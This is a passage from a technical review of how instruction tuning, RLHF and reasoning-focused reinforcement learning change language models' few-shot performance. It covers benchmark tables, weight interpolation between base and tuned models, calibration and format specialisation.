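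| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | −3.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | +1.8 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 62.5 | 63.1 | +0.6 | 64.1 | 5/8 | −5.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.2 | 61.4 | −0.8 | 63.2 | 3/8 | −14.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | −2.3 | 67.4 | 0 | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | +0.6 | 59.6 | 4/8 | −6.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 51.1 | 49.1 | −2.0 | 52.7 | 5/8 | −6.8 |
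| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | −0.3 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | +0.9 | 61.5 | 6/8 | −4.4 |

The base model has the higher few-shot score in nine pairs, and the tuned model in the other nine. The mean change after tuning is −0.3 points, so tuning had almost no overall effect on these scores.

A rough calculation from the dataset sizes gives each average a standard error of about a third of a point, so a gap of a point or less between two models is weak evidence of a difference. By that standard, tuning lowered the score in seven pairs, raised it in four and made no clear difference in seven. The largest loss was 3.9 points, compared with a largest gain of 2.2.

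### Newer models lose less, and larger ones don't

The change depends a good deal on the model's release date. Among Meta's 70B models, it rose from −3.9 for Llama 2 to −1.9 for Llama 3, +0.8 for Llama 3.1 and +1.0 for Llama 3.3. Mistral 7B rose from −3.3 in version 0.1 to +1.8 in version 0.3, and OLMo's 7B model rose from −2.0 to −0.3.

In five of the six generations with two sizes in the table, tuning helped the smaller model more or hurt it less. OLMo 2 is the exception. In Llama 2, for example, the 7B model lost 1.4 points and the 70B model lost 3.9. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 18 models, gained the most from tuning. Some of these differences between sizes are within the noise, but the results don't show the trend seen in Anthropic's 2022 assistants, where small models lost performance and large ones didn't.

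Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 family. They used five-shot prompts on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Tuning raised the score by 3.0 points at 1B and 1.9 at 4B, and lowered it by 2.6 at 12B and 1.6 at 27B. The 1B model scored close to chance before and after tuning, so its gain means little. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, scores changed by at most 0.7 points at the three sizes they tested. Gemma 3 is newer than any model in the table, so tuning can still lower the few-shot scores of newer models.

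Comparing generations suggests that the tuning recipe matters most. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had few-shot scores of 59.4 and 59.3, while the tuned versions scored 58.3 and 61.2. The two Mistral 7B base models were half a point apart, and their tuned versions were 5.6 points apart. In both pairs, few-shot performance fell after the earlier tuning but held steady or improved after the later tuning.

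It is unclear what the developers changed. They may have included more prompts with examples, which helped in the Flan Collection experiments. İrsoy and colleagues point out that Meta averaged several saved copies of Llama 3.3 during training, which may have provided some of the benefit of their own method. A less welcome possibility, which also applies to the instruction-tuning collections, is that later tuning data contained more tasks like those in the benchmark.

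### Mixing the base and tuned weights

A base model and its tuned version have the same structure, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. İrsoy and colleagues made models in between by moving every weight part of the way:

W(λ) = W_base + λ (W_tuned − W_base) = (1 − λ) W_base + λ W_tuned

The tuning strength, λ, is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.48 in the tuned one, a strength of 2/8 sets it to 0.42. The procedure requires no training. The team tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth.

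They intended the mixtures as a substitute for the copies that developers save during post-training. The substitute is only approximate because training does not move the weights in a straight line, so a mixture at half strength is not the model that existed halfway through training.

The team used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests without examples, to check how weaker tuning affects a chat assistant. GPT-4o judges each answer against one from an earlier version of GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

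The best few-shot score came at less than full strength for all 18 models, most often at 4/8 or 5/8. In 17 of them, the best mixture beat both the base and the tuned model. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, where the base model was best. The mixtures beat the better of the base and tuned models by 1.3 points on average and by at most 2.5, in Llama 3 8B. At the same settings, the AlpacaEval win rate was 0.9 to 16.6 percentage points below the tuned model's, with a median drop of 6.5.

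Results differ between the tasks in these averages. The paper gives the best strength for each model on each dataset, which sometimes corresponds to the full tuned model or the plain base model. But it reports scores for both the base and tuned models only on MMLU, so readers cannot tell from the table which tasks account for most of the loss.

### The example of Llama 2 70B

Llama 2 70B lost more from tuning than any other model in the study. It also shows how much of that loss was avoidable:

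| Tuning strength | Few-shot score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 64.8 | not given |
| 2/8 | 65.9 | 16.6 percentage points below the tuned model |
| 5/8 | about 64.5 | at most 1% below the tuned model, in relative terms |
| 1 (tuned) | 60.9 | |

At a strength of 2/8, the model had its best few-shot score but was a much worse assistant. A user who wanted only few-shot classification might accept that, though the gain over the base model was just 1.1 points.

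The mixture 5/8 of the way from the base model to the tuned model had nearly the tuned model's win rate and nearly the base model's few-shot score. Going the rest of the way lowered the few-shot score by about 3.6 points, almost the whole loss, and added next to nothing to the win rate. Meta could therefore have had almost all of the gain in win rate without most of the loss in few-shot performance.

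Llama 3 70B did better still. At 5/8 strength, its few-shot score was about 69.9, higher than both the base model's 68.5 and the tuned model's 66.6, and its win rate again fell by at most 1% in relative terms. The trade-off between few-shot score and win rate was generally worse for smaller models. At half strength, Llama 3 8B scored 2.5 points higher than its base model, but its win rate dropped by 15.8 percentage points.

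### What the best mixture says about in-context learning

İrsoy and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between in-context learning and following instructions. The scores show a trade-off between few-shot accuracy and chat quality, at least near the best few-shot setting. It is less clear that the tuned models lost any ability to learn from examples.

In 17 of the 18 models, some tuning gave a better few-shot score than none. Only Mixtral 8x22B fit the pattern expected if tuning did nothing but harm in-context learning, with the base model scoring highest and every step away from it lowering the score. Mixing the base and tuned models also helped all nine models whose few-shot scores had risen with tuning. They gained an average of 1.1 points over the better of the two, compared with 1.5 points for the nine whose scores had fallen. Since mixing helped almost as much where tuning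 had not lowered the score, it probably does more than restore lost ability.

Averaging weights can improve a network that never uses a prompt. *BUMP* (2026) tested this on pairs of image classifiers, after rearranging the neurons of one network to match those of the other. Mixtures close to either network were more accurate than that network. These peaks were near the two ends, whereas in language models they are often in the middle, so the cause may differ. But the result shows that a peak between two networks need not involve in-context learning.

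Choosing the best strength also exaggerates the gains, because İrsoy and colleagues picked the highest score on the same benchmark they used to report it. With seven mixtures per pair and a standard error of about a third of a point, chance alone could lift the best one by up to half a point above a typical mixture. The gains of OLMo 2 13B, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3, which are 0.4 to 0.6 points, may therefore not be real. Chance can't explain gains of one or two points, or why so many models do best at similar strengths. A test on new data with the strength fixed in advance would show how much of the gains remains.

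The team did not test the models on the 21 datasets without examples, which is the study's most serious gap for the trade-off claim. Its results therefore can't be used to measure how much examples help or to test for a strict trade-off. AlpacaEval covers prompts without examples, but its requests are quite different from tasks such as finding company names in a financial text.

### Mixtures on tests without examples

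Some evidence suggests that mixing also helps without examples. William Fleshman and Benjamin Van Durme, who introduced the method in 2024, found in one experiment that a partly tuned model did better on zero-shot question answering. Hu and colleagues tested several benchmarks of both kinds, mainly using spherical interpolation, a variant that moves the weights along an arc instead of a straight line. Plain averaging gave similar results.

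The table shows their scores for Gemma 3 12B. GPQA tests science, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the MATH scores cover only that benchmark's hardest problems.

| Tuning strength | GPQA, zero-shot | IFEval, zero-shot | MMLU-Pro, 5-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, 3-shot | MATH, 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 34.7 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 43.9 | 57.8 | 26.6 |
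| 0.4 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 61.1 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 35.2 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 61.7 | 43.0 |
| 1 (tuned) | 33.6 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 63.3 | 55.8 |

Some mixtures beat both the base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro, which used five examples, and on GPQA, which used none. Llama 3.1 8B also peaked on GPQA, scoring 33.0% at a strength of 0.7, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. GPQA is a small test, and gaps of one or two points could be noise. Still, if mixing mainly repaired in-context learning, there would be no reason to expect a peak on a test without examples.

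Whether tuning appears to help or harm few-shot performance also depends on the benchmark. Tuning lowered the few-shot score on MMLU-Pro by 2.5 points, but raised it on BIG-Bench Hard by 9 points and on MATH by almost 40.

In the table, the MMLU-Pro score at a strength of 0.5 is within 0.2 points of the best score, so choosing 0.5 in advance would have given nearly the same gain. Hu and colleagues report that this default works well across benchmarks and that the curves are smoother for larger models. For the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, the best mixture scored more than four points higher than the tuned model on MMLU-Pro.

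They were mainly interested in overconfidence. On MMLU-Pro, tuning raised the 12B model's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. Mixing at a strength of 0.4 reduced it to 0.22. Mixing therefore reverses part of the damage tuning does to a model's probabilities, which was the clearest damage in the Spectrum Tuning experiments. It also helped on SimBench, a test of predicting how groups of people answer questions. The best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. *EpiCaR* (2026), which proposes a way to train better-calibrated reasoning models, compares its method with the same kind of mixture.

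However, mixing as a remedy can sharply lower scores on other tests. At the strength that was best for MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B scored nearly 50% lower than the tuned model on IFEval and about 30% lower on MATH. Safety training seems to be especially fragile. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output on which higher scores are safer, the tuned model scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2. Moving one tenth of the way back to the base model, a mixture at 0.9, reduced the score to 58.2 and removed about two thirds of the improvement.

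Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but their results for Qwen2.5 7B don't quite support this. The base model scored 60.3 on ToxiGen, and the mixtures scored between 57.8 and 59.3. The difference is small, but a developer can't assume that a mixture is as safe as the base model, let alone that it keeps most of the tuned model's safety.

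Moving the weights beyond the tuned model, with a strength above 1, does not help either. In one experiment, the IFEval score fell from 75.4% at a strength of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0, and the MATH score fell from 55.1% to 0.6%.

### Averaging across RLHF alone

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, isolated RLHF by averaging the weights of a model from just before and just after it. Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, which they first tuned on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. They then trained it with Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly by a method called rejection sampling:

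1. Take 2,048 prompts and have the model write 32 responses to each.
2. Score the responses with a reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Train the model to imitate the responses it kept, then begin again with new responses.

As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Since the comparison starts from the instruction-tuned model, RLHF, or at least this version of it, caused these losses. Reading comprehension and translation scores also fell most during reinforcement learning in InstructGPT.

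Every remedy the team tried reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes in the model's predictions. At almost every level of reward, averaging preserved more of the model's earlier performance than these methods did. In experiments with PPO, averaging also worked much better than a stronger KL penalty.

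Reading comprehension was the only area where replaying pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx, did better than averaging. Lin and colleagues replayed at most about 1.6 billion tokens from a collection of 1.2 trillion, and they suggest that such a small sample barely covered some abilities.

They explain the success of averaging with a simplified model of a classifier. Suppose that two networks do similar tasks, that each relies on n features of the input, and that they have n₀ of these in common. Each feature fails with probability p. Compared with two unrelated tasks, averaging the networks improves mean accuracy by

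F( √2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n₀) ) − F( (1 − p) √n )

where F is a cumulative distribution function, so that it rises with the number in brackets. If the networks use exactly the same features, then n₀ = n, the two terms are equal and averaging gains nothing. If they share none, the number in the first bracket is √2 times the one in the second, and accuracy improves. A mixture of networks with different features is less likely to go wrong because those features seldom all fail on the same input.

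Language models are far more complicated than the theory assumes, but the team could test one of its predictions. Averaging should help most in a network's early layers, where different tasks should have more in common because those layers deal with simple properties of words. When the team averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on the language tasks went up. This explanation does not involve examples in the prompt, and would apply equally well to zero-shot scores.

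The team also developed a version with a separate ratio for each third of the network, and tried it on two 7B chat models that had been through DPO. They set the average ratio to 0.2, which by the formula in their paper gives the model after RLHF only a fifth of the weight. The results were as follows:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
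| Zephyr 7B β | 8.1 → 9.3 | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

All eight scores rose, so these chat models recovered some performance on the other tasks without doing worse in the judge's comparisons. The gains are small, and those in common sense are probably noise. Like the mixtures of base and tuned models, these results suggest that developers could avoid part of the tax without making a worse assistant. The experiment shows that RLHF can make a model worse at reading comprehension and translation, but because each task has only one score per model, it doesn't show that RLHF makes examples in the prompt less useful.

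## Few-shot prompting in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason

Many recent models go through another kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems with checkable answers. These reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek advised users of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to leave examples out of their prompts because examples worsened its performance. Human feedback had only a small part in the model's training, so RLHF may not be the cause, though the result resembles an extreme form of the claimed trade-off.

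### How the training differs from RLHF

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They trained one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without first instruction-tuning it. During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases, and rewarded correct responses. It gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

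The training algorithm compares each response's reward, r_i, with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes responses with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

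The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, the same low value as in Anthropic's 2022 assistants. The team also replaced the frozen reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from its base version but did not keep it close.

DeepSeek-R1 itself had a longer training:

1. Supervised tuning of the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
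2. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
3. A second round of supervised tuning, which started again from the base model and included writing and other general tasks.
4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with preference-based rewards only in the last 400.

Even the preferences for helpful answers came from another DeepSeek model, which judged pairs of responses. Any weakness with few-shot prompts is therefore evidence about the effects of post-training in general, but little evidence about the effects of human feedback.

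R1-Zero's training prompt contained a general instruction and one question, with no solved examples. In the Flan Collection experiments, supervised tuning without few-shot prompts was enough to make examples hurt performance, so a similar weakness in a reasoning model need not come from reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek's evidence

Guo and colleagues write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, but when describing their tests, they say only that worked examples "may hurt" it. They give no scores with either statement, so the size of the loss and the tasks affected are unclear. Because of this concern, they rewrote the usual few-shot prompts for three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, as zero-shot prompts.

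The R1 evaluation kept three examples in the prompt for DROP, the reading test on which GPT-3's few-shot score fell 7.5 points after RLHF that did not mix in pretraining text. R1's score on DROP rose from 89.8 to 91.1 in the first round of reinforcement learning and from 88.7 to 92.2 in the second. Reinforcement learning evidently did not damage this few-shot score, but without a zero-shot score on the same test, we don't know whether the examples helped.

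### Examples that show only the label

Examples clearly helped R1 in a test by Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*. The models had to place about 550 Amazon reviews on a five-point scale from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Each example consisted of a review and its label, without any reasoning. The table shows accuracy by number of examples for R1, for a 32B model that DeepSeek tuned on reasoning data without reinforcement learning, and for OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o:

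| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |

R1 scored 2.9 to 14.5 points higher with examples than without them in all six few-shot settings. The standard error of each score is under two points, so chance cannot explain the larger gains. The size of the largest gain is less certain, because Huang and Wang drew only one random set of examples for each setting, and R1's score fell by almost nine points between 30 and 50 examples. GPT-4o's largest gain was about the same as R1's.

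The line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive" depends on the people who labelled the reviews, and examples can convey it better than an instruction. R1 therefore probably learned something from the examples in its prompt. The test did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, so it can't show whether R1 learned as much as its base model would have.

### Worked examples in strong chat models

DeepSeek's warning concerned examples with written-out reasoning, long the standard way to test models on mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such examples still help strong models. It used instruction-tuned models from families such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, not reasoning models like R1. The tests were GSM8K, with 1,319 school-level word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by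 step and put its final answer in a box.

Much of the apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from the scoring. Common testing software takes the last number in a response as the answer. If a model puts its answer, 18, in a box and then adds "for the 3 days", the software records 3. Examples that end with "So the answer is" and a number prevent this error. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and reasoning in the examples with "xxx" but kept that final phrase, the examples still helped somewhat. When they replaced the phrase as well, accuracy fell to the zero-shot level.

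They then changed the software to read the number in the box. Their first comparison corrected only the zero-shot score, which gave zero-shot prompting an unfair advantage. They later corrected all the scores and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. For strong models, the few-shot scores were mostly equal to or below the zero-shot score. In tests with other numbers of examples, gains were rare and about 0.2 points.

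Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still improved significantly with examples. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning alone doesn't make worked examples useless. The stronger models had presumably already learned the kind of reasoning the examples showed.

Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than traditional examples, but only occasionally better than no examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

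Their error counts suggest otherwise for Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, the model got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The examples changed which problems it solved while barely changing its accuracy. With more than 180 errors, it also had room to improve, so a ceiling on its score can't explain why the examples failed to help.

### Worked examples in reasoning models

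In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five reasoning models: three small Qwen3 models and two R1-distilled models (7B and 32B). For each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with R1's full reasoning.

Accuracy fell for all five models on both benchmarks, and fell further as the team added examples. One example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4 to 8% on GPQA. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of the drops there are uncertain, but the direction was consistent.

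The R1-distilled models were trained on this kind of reasoning, so an unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause. Wang and colleagues found two other problems in the models' responses. Sometimes a model mistook a similar question for the same one and copied steps from the example. Other times, it failed to adapt the example's method to the new question. In one case, the example problem didn't allow two occupied chairs in a row, while the new problem allowed two but not three. The model wrongly ruled out pairs again.

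Their remedy separates learning from the example and solving the problem:

1. The model lists the similarities and differences between the two questions.
2. It uses this list and the example's reasoning to write down methods that might carry over.
3. It solves the new question with these notes, but without the example in the prompt.

GPT-4.1, a chat model, improved on AIME from 34.0% without examples to 48.0%. A version of the method in which the model also revised its own reasoning raised the R1-distilled 7B model's accuracy by 12 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA. The examples therefore contained information that the models could use, although an ordinary few-shot prompt lowered their accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, but Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed other ways of using more computation on an answer.

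*Absurd World* (2026), a more recent test of reasoning under altered real-world rules, also found losses. A later version of R1 scored 100% without examples and 88 to 98% with them, though examples couldn't have raised a score that was already perfect. Some models without special reasoning training lost more, so the problem isn't specific to reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, fell from 89 to 67% on one set of rules.

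### Why examples might not help

These results have at least three possible explanations. The zero-shot score may be near its ceiling, the examples may lead the model to reason less well, or the model may have lost the ability to learn from examples. A ceiling can explain why examples fail to raise scores, but not why they lower them on AIME. The copying that Wang and colleagues observed supports the second explanation, that worked examples interfere with the model's own reasoning. R1's improvement with examples on the Amazon reviews is evidence that it has not completely lost the ability to learn from them, though a partial loss remains possible.

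To tell these explanations apart, researchers could use a task that neither model can do without examples, such as one with arbitrary labels or a hidden rule. They would give the base model and the reasoning model the same examples, once with answers only and once with worked reasoning. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Answers only | Worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score near its ceiling on familiar tasks | Reasoning model gains as much as base model | Reasoning model gains as much as base model |
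| Worked examples impose a worse way of reasoning | Reasoning model gains as much as base model | Reasoning model gains less, or gets worse |
| Lost ability to learn from examples | Reasoning model gains less | Reasoning model gains less |

Testing a third prompt with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether prompt length alone hurts performance. Testing checkpoints saved between training stages would show where any loss began.

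Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Sorensen and colleagues compared the in-context steerability of Qwen3 14B with that of its base model, but didn't test the training stages in between. DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero would be a good pair to compare, because DeepSeek has released both and they differ only by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. However, Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data, so the base model isn't entirely free of other models' influence.

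### The scores that developers leave out

The trade-off is hard to check even on ordinary benchmarks because of how models are usually tested. Testers tend to give base models few-shot prompts because these models often produce rambling text without examples. Cheng and colleagues excluded base models because their outputs were repetitive or did not follow the instruction. Developers increasingly test tuned models with zero-shot prompts, as DeepSeek did when it rewrote its benchmarks.

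This leaves only the base model's few-shot score, Bₖ, and the tuned model's zero-shot score, T₀. Suppose these are 70 and 75. The tuned model's higher score doesn't show whether tuning helped few-shot performance, because its own few-shot score is missing and could be 65, a drop from the base model, or 85, a gain. The zero-shot change is also unknown, because the base model's zero-shot score is missing.

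Publishing scores for both models doesn't solve the problem if each has only one score per task. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, compared four tuned models with their base versions. Their main subject was how to teach a tuned model new facts without damaging its other abilities. Four of their seven benchmarks show the pattern:

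| Base → tuned | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.6 → 46.5 | 32.4 → 32.8 | 45.3 → 72.7 | 16.6 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 → 53.7 | 42.1 → 42.9 | 57.2 → 80.7 | 27.4 → 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 → 50.6 | 32.4 → 37.7 | 15.6 → 85.3 | 5.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.5 → 47.4 | 47.4 → 34.7 | 62.0 → 85.5 | 26.9 → 79.7 |

Qwen3 8B's scores can't establish a strict trade-off between zero-shot performance and in-context learning, because they come from different tasks. Its score rose on IFEval, which uses no examples, and fell on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, which testers usually run few-shot. Those results seem to fit the trade-off claim, but the model's score almost tripled on MATH, which is also commonly run few-shot.

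The prompt settings make the two losses harder to interpret. Padmanabhan and colleagues used each model's chat template and presented any examples as earlier turns of a conversation. They don't state how many examples they used or whether the base models received the same template. They let Qwen3 8B write out its reasoning on most tests, but turned reasoning off for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro because it lowered the scores. With reasoning on, the model scored 11.3% on MMLU-Pro, barely better than guessing among ten options. A model that solves 80% of hard mathematics problems is unlikely to be that weak, so the test format probably suited it badly. The format may also have lowered its score with reasoning off.

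Further training on 5,000 invented news reports recovered some of the lost performance. It raised Qwen3 8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 47.4 to 53.9, close to the base model's 56.5. The news reports are unlikely to have taught the model to solve those puzzles, and Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that such training moves a model back towards its base version. Its MMLU-Pro score, however, fell to 26.9 with ordinary fine-tuning and rose to 40.7 when the team trained only a small set of added weights.

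Outsiders can measure the effect of tuning on a closed model only if the developer also gives them access to the base version. Wang and colleagues tested how examples in the prompt affected GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, but they had no scores for the corresponding base models, so their results don't show whether training had changed that effect.

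## Why tuning could help without examples and hurt with them

Comparing scores before and after tuning can show that a model changed, but seldom why. To find causes, researchers have mostly studied cases they fully control, such as a model tuned on a single task or a network simple enough to analyse with algebra. Their work suggests four ways the same training could raise zero-shot scores and reduce the benefit of examples. Tuning may change which task a model infers from a prompt, restrict it to one form of answer, alter the weights that draw information from examples, or teach it beforehand what it used to get from the examples. All four could happen in one model, though the last involves no loss of ability.

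### Inferring a different task from the same prompt

A prompt can usually pose more than one task. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, mention a prominent line of work that treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, in which a model weighs up the tasks that might be behind its prompt. The basic idea is a weighted sum over possible tasks t:

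p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, t)

Suppose a model given the film reviews with flipped labels considers only two tasks, ordinary labelling and reversed labelling, and does either one with 95% accuracy. If the examples lead it to put a weight of 0.7 on the reversed task, it will label a bad review "positive" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If tuning lowers that weight to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.23. The model now follows its prior expectations, as Flan-PaLM did, although it can do both tasks as well as before.

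The same shift could raise zero-shot scores. Given a question with no examples, a base model assigns some probability to writing more questions, and tuning moves that probability to answering.

If this is right, lost abilities should return once something restores the old weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a test for this kind of hidden knowledge. Accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the knowledge would score close to zero on the half it had not seen again. The researchers concluded that the knowledge was still there.

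*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) restored old behaviour without retraining. For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before it learned other tasks and wrongly afterwards. They searched for meaningless strings to add to the instruction. In one case, when asked whether one sentence follows from another, the model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task. With the added string, it correctly answered "entailment". A search that aims directly at the right answer might produce it even if the model could no longer do the task, so the searches that aimed only at part of an explanation are better evidence that the ability remained.

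According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), other researchers have also recovered lost abilities with a different prompt or a few old examples, or found traces of those abilities in a network's internal values. Symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning fit this pattern because both restored much of the ability to follow examples after little training.

But a change in how the model interprets the prompt cannot easily explain every loss. Fifteen French sentences with their English translations leave little doubt about the task, yet when given such examples, OpenAI's 175B model translated much worse after RLHF that included no pretraining text than it had before RLHF.

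### One form of answer for every prompt

In an extreme case, a tuned model can keep using the answer format it was trained on even on unrelated tasks. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, tuned mT5 XXL, a 13B model from Google, on RTE alone, where every training answer was "True" or "False". After 300 steps, the model also gave "True" or "False" as its answer to about 90% of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, although each prompt contained a solved example with an ordinary answer. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of requests for German translations. The researchers call this format specialisation.

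They also developed a remedy, ProMoT, which keeps the form of the answer out of the model's own weights:

1. Freeze the model and train only a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input. It has little capacity, so it mainly learns the form of the answer.
2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place, and tune the model on the same task.
3. Remove the soft prompt when using the model for tasks with other forms of answer.

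The table shows scores with one example in the prompt. CB and WiC are classification tasks with the same form of answer as RTE.

| Test | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| WiC | 49.69 | 50.00 | 51.41 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web Questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| XSum, summarisation | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |

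Ordinary tuning reduced scores on TriviaQA, Web Questions, translation and summarisation almost to zero, but scores did not fall on the two tasks that shared RTE's format. The average over all eight tests fell by only 2.1 points because a large gain on CB offset losses elsewhere.

ProMoT prevented most of the damage and still scored 92.8 on RTE, compared with 92.1 for ordinary tuning. The model therefore did not need to give up question answering or summarisation to learn RTE. In one example, where the task was to summarise a motor race, the original model named the wrong Grand Prix, the ordinarily tuned model wrote "True", and the ProMoT model named the right race.

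Wang, Si and colleagues also found that the model learns the format first. They shuffled RTE's labels, so the model could learn the form of the answers from the data but not which answer was correct. They then compared the gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights, for the real and shuffled data. At the start, their cosine similarity was close to 1, meaning they pointed almost the same way. After 400 steps, it had fallen to about 0.2.

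Adding demonstrations to the training prompts did not solve the problem by itself. When the team put one solved RTE example in every prompt and tuned the model in the ordinary way, the model scored 0.03 on TriviaQA. Demonstrations did help in the Flan Collection experiments, but those covered many tasks with different answer formats.

Variety in the tuning tasks matters a good deal, even when there are only two. After tuning on a mixture of RTE and translation into French, the model scored 15.8 on TriviaQA, and its average over the eight tests rose above the original model's. It still scored below 1 on German translation and on both summarisation tests. RLHF prompts vary far more than this mixture, so RLHF is very unlikely to cause a collapse like the one after tuning on RTE alone. A milder preference for an assistant's usual style is plausible and could explain part of the loss on tasks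 that require a very short answer or an unusual notation, such as MultiWoZ.

ProMoT also works less well for some tasks. After the team used it to teach the model French translation, the model's one-example score on TriviaQA was 13.6 and its score on XSum was 1.5, both below the original model's. Either the soft prompt did not absorb everything that made the model specialise, or the tuning did some other damage.

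### Attention weights that stop using the examples

Lee and colleagues examine how tuning could affect the part of a network that processes the examples, whereas format specialisation concerns the model's output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention determines how information passes between positions in the prompt. Query and key weights set how much each position counts, and value weights determine what information it passes on.

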